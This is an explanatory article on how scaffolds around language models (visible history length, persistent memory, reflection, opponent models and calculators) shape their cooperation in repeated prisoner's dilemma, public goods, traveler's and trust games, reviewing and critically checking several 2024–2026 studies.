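# How memory, reflection and tools change the way one language model plays strategic games

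## Repeated games, and what surrounds a model when it plays one

A large language model is a trained network that takes a text and returns a probability for each possible continuation. Since about 2023, researchers have had such models play the small games that economists and biologists use to study cooperation. In these games, two players choose at the same time, earn points that depend on both choices, and then play again. A model needs a program to describe the game in words, show it what has happened so far, read a move out of its reply and keep the score. The program may also keep notes on earlier opponents, have the model review its own play, ask for a forecast of the other player's next move, or do the arithmetic.

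Strictly, the *model* is the trained weights alone. The *scaffold* is everything around the weights that shapes their input or acts on their output, and a *configuration* is one model together with one scaffold. People usually publish game results under the model's name, although the whole configuration plays the game. Changing the scaffold can change play even when the weights stay the same, which makes it unclear how much of a score is due to the weights.

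### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. With the row player's points first, the payoffs are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is the choice that earns the most against a given choice by the other player. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3; against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0, so defection is the best response either way. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The single-round game has exactly one, in which both players defect and earn 1 point each, although they would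 earn 3 each if both cooperated.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether real players would learn to reach the equilibrium, so they persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind one hundred times. The colleagues often cooperated. Repetition allows cooperation because players can base each move on what happened in earlier rounds. A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that gives a move for every possible record of past play. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. *Permanent retaliation*, which game theorists call grim trigger, cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.

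Suppose one player uses permanent retaliation, and after every round there is a chance δ that another round follows. Cooperating throughout earns the other player 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5 at once and at best 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in all. Cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The same result follows without the algebra. A betrayal gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in each later round, so it has no net benefit once the players can expect at least one more round, and at δ = 1/2 they expect exactly one. Above this threshold, two players who both use permanent retaliation are in a Nash equilibrium and cooperate forever. Tit-for-tat needs a higher δ to sustain cooperation because its punishment is milder. A player facing it can defect once, cooperate through a single round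 of punishment, and then return to mutual cooperation, earning 5 and 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3. This gives no advantage only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3.

Mutual defection in every round remains an equilibrium at any δ, and so do many arrangements between that and full cooperation. So if we know only that a configuration "plays an equilibrium", we don't know much about whether it cooperates.

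The length of the game matters as much as the payoffs. If both players know which round is the last, both defect in it, because no later round remains in which to punish them. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experiments with language models have used both known and uncertain endings. Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0 and told each model that the game would last ten rounds. The formula would put the threshold at 2/5 for those payoffs, but it does not apply when the last round is known, and constant defection is the equilibrium. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, used payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, which again give a threshold of 1/2, and stated in every prompt that another round would follow with 99% probability,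 far above that threshold. Constant defection is still an equilibrium in this second game, but it is one of many, and it gives both players less than mutual cooperation would.

### One round, step by step

A language model retains nothing between calls, and its weights do not change during play. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of how developers give LLM agents a memory, describes the bare model as a "stateless text generator". If the prompt for round 7 leaves out round 6, the model has no record of round 6 when it chooses its move. Anything a player appears to learn about its opponent comes from text that the scaffold has included in the prompt again.

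In Liu and colleagues' set-up, a *history length* of 2 means that the scaffold shows the model the two most recent rounds. In round 7 of a prisoner's dilemma, those are rounds 5 and 6.

1. The scaffold assembles the prompt. It fills a template with the player's number, the round number, the rules and payoffs, the 99% chance of another round, and an instruction to maximise the total payoff in the long run. Below that it prints one line each for rounds 5 and 6, with both players' moves and the points that resulted.
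2. The model answers. The template asks for at most 500 words of reasoning and then, on a new line, a code: A0 to cooperate or A1 to defect. The codes avoid the loaded words. Because the software samples the answer with some randomness, the same prompt can produce different moves on different occasions.
3. The scaffold parses the answer. It looks for the code in the required format and turns it into a move. The reasoning has no further part in the game.
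4. The scaffold stores the result. With the other player's move in hand it looks up the payoffs and adds round 7 to the record. The prompt for round 8 will show rounds 6 and 7, and round 5 will be gone.

The third step means that the model can't see its reasoning from earlier rounds. Suppose it wrote in round 7 that it would defect once as a warning and then return to cooperation. The researchers keep that sentence for their analysis, but the history lines hold only moves and points, so the call in round 8 shows the defection but not the plan behind it. The model has to infer the reason for its own past move from that history, much as it does with the opponent's.

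Akata and colleagues built the same loop differently at nearly every step. Their scaffold wrote the history as full sentences and labeled the choices with neutral letters, J and F. It asked for a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at one time, and took whichever letter had the higher probability, so the model could not reason in writing before it moved. Both designs are scaffolds even without added modules, and neither is the natural one.

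Du reduces all such systems to a loop of reading and writing. Before each move, a read operation selects something from a store and passes it to the model with the current input and the goal. After the move, a write operation updates the store. In the example above, the read operation returns the last two rounds and the write operation appends one line. Du stresses that a write operation can also summarise, merge duplicates, settle contradictions or delete. The stored text affects the next move, and that move affects what the scaffold stores next, so one bad entry can distort play for many rounds.

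### Five additions to the round

Most of what researchers have added to game-playing models falls under five headings, which differ in where they enter the round.

| Addition | What it does |
|---|---|
| Visible history | Before the call, copies past rounds of the current game into the prompt |
| Persistent memory | Keeps stored text after a game ends and puts it into the prompts of later games |
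| Reflection loop | Has the model review its past play, then carries its written conclusions into later prompts |
| Opponent model | Before the choice, supplies a prediction of what the other player will do |
| Calculator or solver | Runs a program outside the model on payoffs or probabilities and returns a number, a move or a strategy |

Visible history and persistent memory can contain the same text, but only persistent memory remains available after the game ends. When Akata and colleagues had 195 people each play two games against GPT-4, an OpenAI model, they reset the prompt between games so that nothing from the first could influence the second. GPT-4 therefore had a visible history but no persistent memory. A scaffold that carried the first game's record, or a one-line assessment of the player, into the second game would have provided both.

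A reflection loop saves the conclusions of a model's reasoning and shows them to the model again in later calls, whereas ordinary reasoning before a move is lost when the call ends, as in round 7 above. Du gives the example of Reflexion, a 2023 system that stores the model's written self-criticism after each attempt at a task and includes it in the next attempt. The stored conclusions are interpretations, and they can stay in the prompt after the evidence for them is gone. For example, a note that the opponent is unreliable may remain long after the defection that led to it has dropped out of the visible rounds.

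An opponent model can be very simple. Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a procedure they call social chain-of-thought. The same weights produced the prediction and the move, and the scaffold only added the request to predict first. Other opponent models are separate programs that fit a pattern to past moves, or descriptions of the opponent that the experimenter supplies. Opponent models are usually used for coordination or *exploitation*, which means gaining at another player's expense by responding to a regularity in that player's behaviour.

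A solver can't predict an opponent's moves without a model of that opponent. Suppose the opponent model gives a 0.8 chance of cooperation in the next round. With the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, a calculator then returns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points for cooperating and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 for defecting. Both figures are correct, and a player who follows them will defect. But they leave out how the opponent responds afterwards, and defecting is a blunder if the opponent retaliates permanently and δ is high. Adding a calculator can therefore lead to a worse decision even when it makes all the arithmetic correct. A useful solver for a repeated game needs the opponent's whole strategy as input, or at least a guess at how the 0.8 will change after a betrayal.

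Developers often install several of these additions together. Comparing the full system with the bare model then measures their combined effect, and only further runs with single parts removed can show which additions caused it.

### Behaviour as a function of three things

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, offer a compact notation, which they developed for AI systems in use and which carries over to games:

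B = f(M, S, C)

B is behaviour, M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold and C is the context. In the paper, the context includes the users, the kind of task and the arrangements for oversight. In a game, it includes the payoffs, the number of rounds and the other player. A model's moves are usually sampled, so B is best read as a distribution over moves. Researchers summarise this distribution with a figure such as the *cooperation rate*, the share of decisions in which a player chooses the cooperative action. The paper argues that tests of M alone cannot determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

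If M and C stay fixed and S changes from S₀ to S₁, the difference f(M, S₁, C) − f(M, S₀, C) measures *scaffold sensitivity*, which can differ between models. Suppose one visible round raises one model's cooperation rate from 10% to 90% and another's from 80% to 90%. The scaffold's effect is 80 percentage points for the first model and 10 for the second. The 70-point gap is an *interaction effect*, the part of a scaffold's effect that depends on which model it surrounds. The two models cooperate at very different rates under the first scaffold and at the same rate under the second, so a ranking of models by cooperativeness under one scaffold may not hold under another.

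Holding C fixed is difficult. In the main experiments of Liu and colleagues, all the players in a game run on the same model with the same history length. Lengthening one player's history therefore lengthens its opponents' histories too, and the opponents are part of the context. The measured change combines a player's response to the longer record with its response to opponents who now behave differently. Separating the two requires giving the longer record to only some of the players, which Liu and colleagues also did in some games.

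### Which strategies a scaffold makes possible

A scaffold does more than push behaviour one way or the other. It sets the limits of what a configuration can do at all, because no player can respond to an event that has left no mark on its input. Biologists who study reciprocity have worked this out for much simpler players. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, compare three kinds. Unconditional players recall nothing and can only cooperate with some constant probability. Reactive players recall the other player's last move. Memory-1 players recall both last moves, and four probabilities of cooperating describe their strategy completely:

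p = (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD)

The first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the other player's. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) because it cooperates whenever the second letter is C. Each set of strategies contains the one before it, so a player who recalls more can use every strategy available to a player who recalls less.

The scaffold determines which strategies a language model can play. Tit-for-tat requires knowing the opponent's previous move, so a model can play it when the prompt shows one past round but not at a history length of 0, whatever its weights contain. Liu and colleagues call the rounds at a history length of 0 "effectively independent one-shot games". Their template still prints the round number, so the model could in principle behave differently in round 300 than in round 3, but not in response to anything the opponent had done. A low cooperation rate under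 such a scaffold is therefore not evidence that the model is unwilling to reciprocate.

Permanent retaliation is more demanding because it depends on whether the other player has *ever* defected, and a model that sees only the last ten rounds cannot see an earlier defection. The configuration needs either the complete record or a stored note, which can be a single line in memory recording that the opponent once defected.

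The mark can also arise by accident. If the visible lines include the player's own moves, as they do in both experiments described here, the player's last defection can stand in for the betrayal that caused it. Under the rule (1, 0, 0, 0) in the notation above, a player cooperates only after a round in which both players cooperated. It defects after a betrayal, sees its own defection in the next prompt, defects again, and continues without end, even though the prompt never shows more than one round. This imitates a lasting grudge imperfectly, because the player's own slip can also start the retaliation, and the retaliation stops if both players happen to cooperate in the same round.

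The number of possible strategies grows quickly with the number of past moves a player can use. There are 2 unconditional deterministic strategies, 4 reactive ones and 16 memory-1 strategies, which use both players' last moves. With two full rounds to use, there are 65,536. Schmid and colleagues found that more memory raised payoffs when both players had it, but didn't give a player an edge over an opponent with less. They simulated pairs of players who repeatedly tried random strategies from their own set and tended to keep those with higher payoffs. The game was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator loses 0.2 and the other player gains 1, so full cooperation gives each player 0.8. Two memory-1 players averaged about 0.48 each, two reactive players 0.38 and two unconditional players 0.04. When a memory-1 player met a reactive one, the reactive player came out slightly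 ahead, by 0.40 to 0.38.

These simulated players search blindly through a list of strategies, and a language model does not, so the figures can't be used to predict how any particular model will play. But they do give reason to doubt that a longer record always helps the player who has it.

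## How many past rounds the model sees

The number of past rounds the model sees is the easiest part of a scaffold to change, because a researcher can edit one number and keep the same weights and the same game. Showing the model one or two past rounds instead of none usually raises cooperation, often by a lot. The effect of adding rounds beyond that depends on the game, the opponent and the model. In most experiments cooperation fell, sometimes very sharply, but in one case a model went back to cooperating when it saw more rounds.

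### From 0 to 80 visible rounds

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test. They took seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and ran each at nine history lengths: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. They repeated every run three times, and all the players in a game were copies of one model. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games whose single-round equilibrium leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would:

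- **Public goods game.** Three players each hold 1 point and either put it into a common pool or keep it. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally. If everyone contributes, each ends with 1.5 points, but a player who keeps the point while the other two contribute ends with 2.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Equal claims are paid in full. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower one, and 2 points pass from the higher claimant to the lower. Claiming 4 against 5 therefore earns 6, and the same temptation to undercut leads all the way down to 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
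- **Trust game.** Mutual cooperation pays 10 points each and mutual defection 4. One player can earn 20 by defecting against a cooperator, who then gets nothing. The other player has no such temptation, because defecting against a cooperator earns that player only 6.

Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in the public goods game when the chance of another round is at least 1/2. The threshold is 1/4 in the traveler's dilemma and 5/8 in the trust game. With the chance at 99%, it could have sustained cooperation in all three games.

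The table gives cooperation rates in percent for some of the 28 combinations of model and game, which Liu and colleagues call settings.

| Game | Model | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| | Mistral-7B | 81.7 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 85.3 |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 2.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Public goods | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
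| | Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| | Llama-4-Scout-17B | 35.2 | 0.4 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| Trust game | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5.3 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 90.2 | 98.3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models reached 99% or more when they could see just one past round. Five of them stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 100% at every longer history. GPT-OSS-20B fell to 36.2% with five rounds visible, which accounted for most of its total decline.

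Reciprocity may not fully explain why cooperation jumps when the model sees one past round instead of none. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate rose from 2.7% to 100.0%, and a rate of 100.0% allows at most one defection across three games. The model must therefore have cooperated in round 1 as well, when there were no past moves to reciprocate. In that round, the two prompts differ only in how many past rounds they say the player can see. Perhaps the mere mention of a visible history makes the model treat the game as a repeated one. But the averages can't rule out that the model also cooperates in round 1 when it sees no history, and then stops.

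Showing the model only one past round also produces some oddly extreme results. Llama-4-Scout-17B almost never claimed 5 in the traveler's dilemma when it saw one round, but almost always did when it saw two. With the same change, Gemma-3-12B went from 0.0% to 74.0% in the public goods game. A model that sees one round gets nearly the same prompt whenever the last round ended the same way. If it reliably defects after mutual defection, the first round of mutual defection determines the rest of the game. The same applies if it reliably cooperates after mutual cooperation.

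Cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 settings when the number of visible rounds rose from 2 to 80. In 15 of those, it fell by more than 20 percentage points. The three smaller declines were all in Mistral-7B, whose cooperation rate in the trust game fell only 3 points, from 37.8% to 34.8%. In the other ten settings, the rates at 2 and 80 rounds differed by no more than 1.3 points.

As the models saw more past rounds, cooperation by GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B declined in all four games. For each of the other five models, it declined in some games and held steady in others. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully in the traveler's dilemma, but its cooperation fell sharply in the trust game. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did the reverse. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation held steady in the prisoner's dilemma but dropped in the trust game from 92.7% when it saw two past rounds to 7.3% when it saw eighty.

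Models with similarly low cooperation rates can also earn quite different payoffs. At 80 rounds in the traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B chose the cooperative claim 8.0% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 2.7%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B earned 3.97 points a round, about what two players get by both claiming 4, while GPT-OSS-20B earned 2.17, close to the equilibrium payoff of 2.

The evidence for a decline is mainly the number of settings that show it, and any single figure is much weaker evidence. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's rate in the traveler's dilemma was 78.4% at five rounds, 100.0% at ten, 66.6% at twenty and 34.2% at forty. The last figure has a standard deviation of 46.6 points, which is what one run near 100% and two near zero would give. In that case, none of the three games had a rate close to the 34% average.

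Liu and colleagues also report each model's average reward in two ways, once with all rounds counted equally and once with early rounds weighted more heavily. Comparing the two shows roughly when cooperation broke down. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Gemma-3-12B had an early-weighted average of 6.32 points and a plain average of 5.19, while Llama-3.3-70B had 5.70 and 4.66. With two visible rounds, the two averages were nearly equal for both models. So with the long history, play got worse as the record filled up.

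### Checking the figures

Some details of the paper don't fit together, and two of them affect how to read the results.

Liu and colleagues describe games of 500 rounds, but they also write that each game continued with probability 0.99 after every round, up to a maximum of 500. Most likely the software played all 500 rounds of every game and the 99% appeared only in the prompt. The stated total of 378,000 reasoning traces is exactly 7 models × 4 games × 9 history lengths × 3 runs × 500 rounds, the description of a follow-up experiment mentions "3 independent runs of 500 rounds each", and one of the printed traces comes from round 500. If every game did run to 500 rounds, the players at the longest setting had a full 80-round record for 420 of them. If the software did apply the 0.99 rule, games lasted about 99 rounds on average, fewer than one in a hundred reached the maximum, and an 80-round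 history was full only near the end of a typical game.

The second point concerns the ten settings without a decline, which Liu and colleagues call *memory immune*. They define these as settings with at least 95% cooperation at all history lengths. Their own results don't quite bear out the count:

- With zero visible rounds included, only Llama-3.3-70B in the traveler's dilemma qualifies.
- From one round on, eight settings qualify.
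- From two rounds on, nine do. The tenth, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, dips to 94.1%, 92.0% and 90.2% at three, five and ten rounds before it recovers.

The word "immune" is a bigger problem than the miscount. In seven of the ten settings, the cooperation rate was at least 99.8% at every history length of two rounds or more. The records in those games contained almost no defections, so the sweep doesn't show how these models would have responded to a long record that contained some. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B provides better evidence of resistance. In the public goods game, it cooperated around 98% of the time with long histories, so those histories still included occasional defections and it mostly cooperated anyway.

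A smaller discrepancy affects the prisoner's dilemma. Under the listed payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, two players who independently cooperate with probability p earn an average of 100 + 100p points each per round. With no visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 36.0% of the time, which should have earned it about 136 points a round, but Liu and colleagues report 113.7. At that history length, the rewards of all seven models are close to 100 + 100p², the average they would earn if a round with one defector gave the pair a total of 200 points instead of 300. The error may be only in the reward calculation, in which case the cooperation rates are unaffected. But if the models really played for different payoffs, the incentive to defect may have been smaller than the paper states, which could partly explain why they cooperated so much in this game.

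### Many neighbours and a short memory

*How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) tested a group much larger than a pair or trio, with 100 agents on a two-dimensional surface, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. At each of 500 steps, each agent chose whether to cooperate or defect and where to move, then played a prisoner's dilemma with every other agent within a fixed radius. Payoffs shrank with distance.

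The scaffold kept a separate record for each pair of agents and showed the last 0, 1, 2 or 3 encounters with every neighbour in range. It also gave each agent a personality, in the form of numerical scores for five traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. Hishiki and colleagues later repeated the experiment without the personalities. The cooperation rates were:

| Encounters shown per neighbour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
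|---|---|---|---|---|
| With assigned personalities | 89.9% | 26.0% | 13.9% | 7.8% |
| Without personalities | 96.2% | 83.4% | 75.0% | 50.9% |

Agents with personalities but no memory gathered in large, stable groups of cooperators. When they remembered one encounter, groups formed, collapsed and formed again. With three remembered encounters, almost all agents defected and kept apart, averaging 2.5 neighbours, fewer than the 3.1 they would have had if scattered at random.

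This looks like the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found at short histories, where the first visible round raised cooperation, but zero memory means something different here. Even with zero memory, the prompt listed every neighbour's current move, so an agent could already respond to defectors. The first remembered encounter only added an older event to that information.

Several features of the set-up make remembering old events harmful. The software flipped 3% of all choices at random, so an agent with the 17.6 neighbours typical of the no-memory runs would meet at least one accidental defection in about four steps out of ten. An agent also made one choice for all its neighbours, so it couldn't punish one without defecting against the rest. An agent that remembered an accidental defection could therefore end up defecting against uninvolved neighbours, who would then remember that defection.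 Moving away from defectors was also reasonable, since agents lost points when they defected against each other but lost nothing when alone.

The claim that even minimal memory suppresses cooperation looks less general in light of the table's second row. The first remembered encounter lowered cooperation by 64 percentage points among agents with personalities and by 13 among those without. Hishiki and colleagues think that agents with low agreeableness or high neuroticism start the distrust, which memory then spreads. At one remembered encounter, agreeableness scores did correlate with cooperation, at 0.55. However, there were only three runs per memory length without personalities, compared with ten with them, and all the results come from one model. An earlier version of the paper also reported results for a small Gemma model, but Hishiki and colleagues have left them out of the revision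 until they can validate them.

### Opponents that always defect

An older result points the other way. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. To decide how many past rounds to show, they first tested the models against an opponent that defected in every round. Defection is the only sensible reply once a player has recognised such an opponent, so they looked for a history length at which the models started defecting and kept doing so.

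Fontana and colleagues compared round-by-round behavior when the models saw ten past rounds and when they saw the complete record. In both cases, Llama 2 moved to steady defection after roughly 5 to 10 rounds. It kept defecting to the end when it saw ten rounds, but with the complete record it soon began to cooperate again. After about round 50 it cooperated all the time, earning 0 points a round where defection would have earned 1. Fontana and colleagues then tried other lengths, found that those around ten gave the defection they expected, and used ten for everything that followed. Llama 3 defected throughout whether it saw ten rounds or the complete record, and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating in about a fifth of its decisions in both cases.

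Llama 2 returned to cooperation after a defection, which counts as forgiveness by the usual definition. But the opponent did nothing to invite this, and the prompt included running totals of each player's moves. By round 60 these would have shown 59 defections by the opponent and no cooperation. Fontana and colleagues suggest two causes acting together, a leaning towards positive words and difficulty in using long prompts, but they did not test them separately. With either cause, it is hard to see the behaviour as a strategy.

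Tuning the history length this way is a reasonable way to catch a configuration that doesn't work, but it limits how far the findings apply. Fontana and colleagues described Llama 2 as more cooperative than people usually are, but that description applies to Llama 2 with a ten-round record. The model also took up to ten rounds to settle on defection, and many of the earlier experiments had ended by then.

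Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, changed the record of past rounds in the middle of a game. Two small OpenAI models and two of Google's Gemini Flash models played 20 rounds against an opponent that always defected. At round 14 the scaffold either left the record alone, removed the opponent's defections from it, or cut it to the last three or the last seven rounds. Their main finding is that erasing the defections made cooperation collapse further.

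The numbers don't support this. Cooperation fell by 5.06 percentage points after the defections disappeared from the record, and by 5.36 points when the record was left unchanged. Each of the four conditions has 288 decisions after round 14, so these two falls differ by about one decision. Cooperation fell most, by 7.04 points, after the cut to seven rounds, and least, by 4.37 points, after the cut to three. Monoli and colleagues call the seven-round cut the most aggressive, although it keeps more of the record than the three-round cut. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance with so few decisions, especially since decisions in the same game are likely to resemble each other.

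The experiment shows only that, after 14 rounds against a constant defector, trimming or cleaning the record made no detectable difference to these models taken together. This is roughly what one should expect, because the opponent kept defecting. New evidence replaced whatever the scaffold had removed, and defecting was still the right choice with or without the old rounds. Half of the runs also had a separate memory feature switched off, which may have diluted any effect. Testing whether erasure helps a player forgive would require an opponent that could cooperate again.

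### Why more history can push either way

A longer history gives the model new information only if the extra rounds differ from the recent ones. When both players always cooperate, as happened with five models in the prisoner's dilemma, the extra rounds repeat the same line. The same is true against an opponent that always defects. After a few rounds such a record adds nothing new, so any change in play at longer lengths, such as Llama 2's return to cooperation, comes from how the model handles a long prompt.

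Mixed records are different because a longer history is more likely to include a defection. Suppose two players intend to cooperate, but each defects by mistake in 1% of rounds. The chance that the visible history contains at least one defection is about 4% for two rounds, 18% for ten and 80% for eighty. A player that cooperates only when it sees no defections would usually cooperate if it saw two rounds, but rarely if it saw eighty, and its own retaliation would add more defections to the record. Real models are not this strict, but this is a reason to expect longer histories to reduce cooperation wherever players make mistakes and hold them against each other.

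Whether such mistakes enter the record depends partly on the game. With no history, no model in the trust game cooperated more than 15% of the time, and in the public goods game only Mistral-7B exceeded 12%. Models that start out cooperating so rarely are likely to defect early, and a long history keeps those defections in the record. In the prisoner's dilemma, most models cooperated from the start whenever the scaffold gave them any history, so there were no early defections to keep.

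The opponent also matters, because a copy of the model reacts to the model's moves, so one defection can bring on another, while a scripted defector plays the same way regardless. This feedback probably doesn't explain the whole decline in cooperation that Liu and colleagues measured. When they paired a player that saw 2 rounds with one that saw 80 in the trust game, the player with the longer record cooperated less in all five models.

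Finally, models respond differently to the same kind of record. With two past rounds visible in the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 92.7% of decisions and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in 98.0%, so both had some defections in their records. With eighty rounds visible, one of them had almost stopped cooperating, while the other cooperated in 98.3% of decisions.

Research on people and on simple programmed players is just as divided. Hishiki and colleagues list studies in which longer memory supported cooperation, others in which it kept players punishing each other, and others in which an intermediate length worked best. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which very long records made people hold grudges and cooperate less.

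## Why a longer record can make a model less forgiving

Models that cooperate less when they see more past rounds may be failing to forgive, since a longer record keeps old defections in view. They may also handle long prompts badly, or correctly conclude from the record that their partner is hostile. In follow-up experiments, Liu and colleagues showed that prompt length can't be the whole cause. It is harder to tell how much of the remaining decline is a failure to forgive, because a cooperation rate doesn't measure forgiveness.

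### What counts as forgiveness

A player forgives when it returns to cooperation after the other player has defected. A reactive player recalls only the other player's last move, so two probabilities describe its whole strategy: p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, so it returns to cooperation only after the other player does. A player with a higher q sometimes returns to cooperation before the other player does.

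An unconditional cooperator has p = q = 1. It cooperates even after every defection, so a partner can exploit it forever. A forgiving player has a q above 0 but below p, so a partner that defects gets less cooperation in return.

Forgetting a defection is different from forgiving it. If a model sees only the last two rounds and its partner last defected in round 3, it has nothing to forgive in round 10. Measuring forgiveness therefore requires looking at the decisions a model makes while it can still see a defection by its partner. The averages Liu and colleagues report cover all rounds, with and without visible defections.

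### Two players who copy each other and sometimes slip

Theorists have known for decades that tit-for-tat does badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and player A defects by accident in round 2:

| Round | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates |
| 3 | cooperates | defects |
| 4 | defects | cooperates |
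| 5 | cooperates | defects |

The players take turns retaliating until one of them makes another mistake. If the player who was about to defect cooperates instead, both players go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects instead, both players defect until the next mistake.

Let ε be the chance of a mistake and c the long-run cooperation rate. A player cooperates either because the partner cooperated and the player made no mistake, or because the partner defected and the player did make one:

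c = (1 − ε)c + ε(1 − c)

The solution is c = 1/2 for any ε above 0, so rarer mistakes only delay the decline. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players average 2.25 points a round instead of 3. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* also lists 1/2 for tit-for-tat when errors are rare. In the same list, the strategy (1, 0, 0, 0), which imitates permanent retaliation using only one round of memory, ends with a cooperation rate of 0 against itself.

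*Generous tit-for-tat* fixes the problem by keeping p at 1 and raising q above 0. The question is how far q can go before the partner gains by defecting. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains T − R = 2 points. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the partner R − S = 3 points. The betrayal doesn't pay if 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q can be at most 1/3. A partner who defects in every round earns 5q + (1 − q) on average, which is no better than 3 as long as q is at most 1/2. The lower of the two limits applies:

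q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund used this formula in a 1992 *Nature* article on populations of reactive strategies. The formula applies when another round is practically certain, but even at a 99% chance of continuation the limit falls only to about 0.327. With q at 1/3 and mistakes in 1% of moves, two generous players cooperate about 97% of the time and average 2.97 points per round.

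*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* gives a similar limit for a game in which players take turns and can give up c so that the other gains b. If a player cooperates and the other defects, the player can forgive with probability at most 1 − c/((1 − 2ε)b). Without errors (ε = 0), this limit is 1 − c/b, which matches the first part of the formula above for these payoffs. Errors lower it slightly.

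In this theory, a longer record need not do harm. Generous tit-for-tat uses only the last round, so a player following it would behave the same with 1 visible round or 80. According to *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, strategies that support stable cooperation become more common, relative to those that support stable defection, as players can use more past moves. Almost all of the cooperative strategies remain approximate equilibria when errors are very rare. If language models cooperate less with a longer record, the cause must be how they use it.

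### Replacing most of the record

To separate the effect of the record's length from that of its content, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all but the most recent with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. They did this mainly in the trust game. The two players still added real rounds as they played. The table shows cooperation rates in percent, with the ordinary two-round history for comparison.

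| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 45.4 | 37.8 |

The invented rounds helped, which is strong evidence that the number of lines in the prompt was not the whole problem, at least for the four models whose cooperation had collapsed.

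The players in the last two columns see the same number of real rounds, but all five models cooperated more when the invented rounds were added, by 8 to 47 percentage points. So the replacement both removed old defections and added 78 rounds of evidence that the partner was trustworthy. A neutral filler of the same length would have shown how much of the recovery came from each.

The recovery also faded quickly as more real rounds returned to the record. With 40 invented and 40 real rounds, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 10.6% of the time and Llama-4-Scout-17B 11.6%, although half of the record showed perfect cooperation. The invented rounds were always the oldest ones, so the models may have given more weight to recent play.

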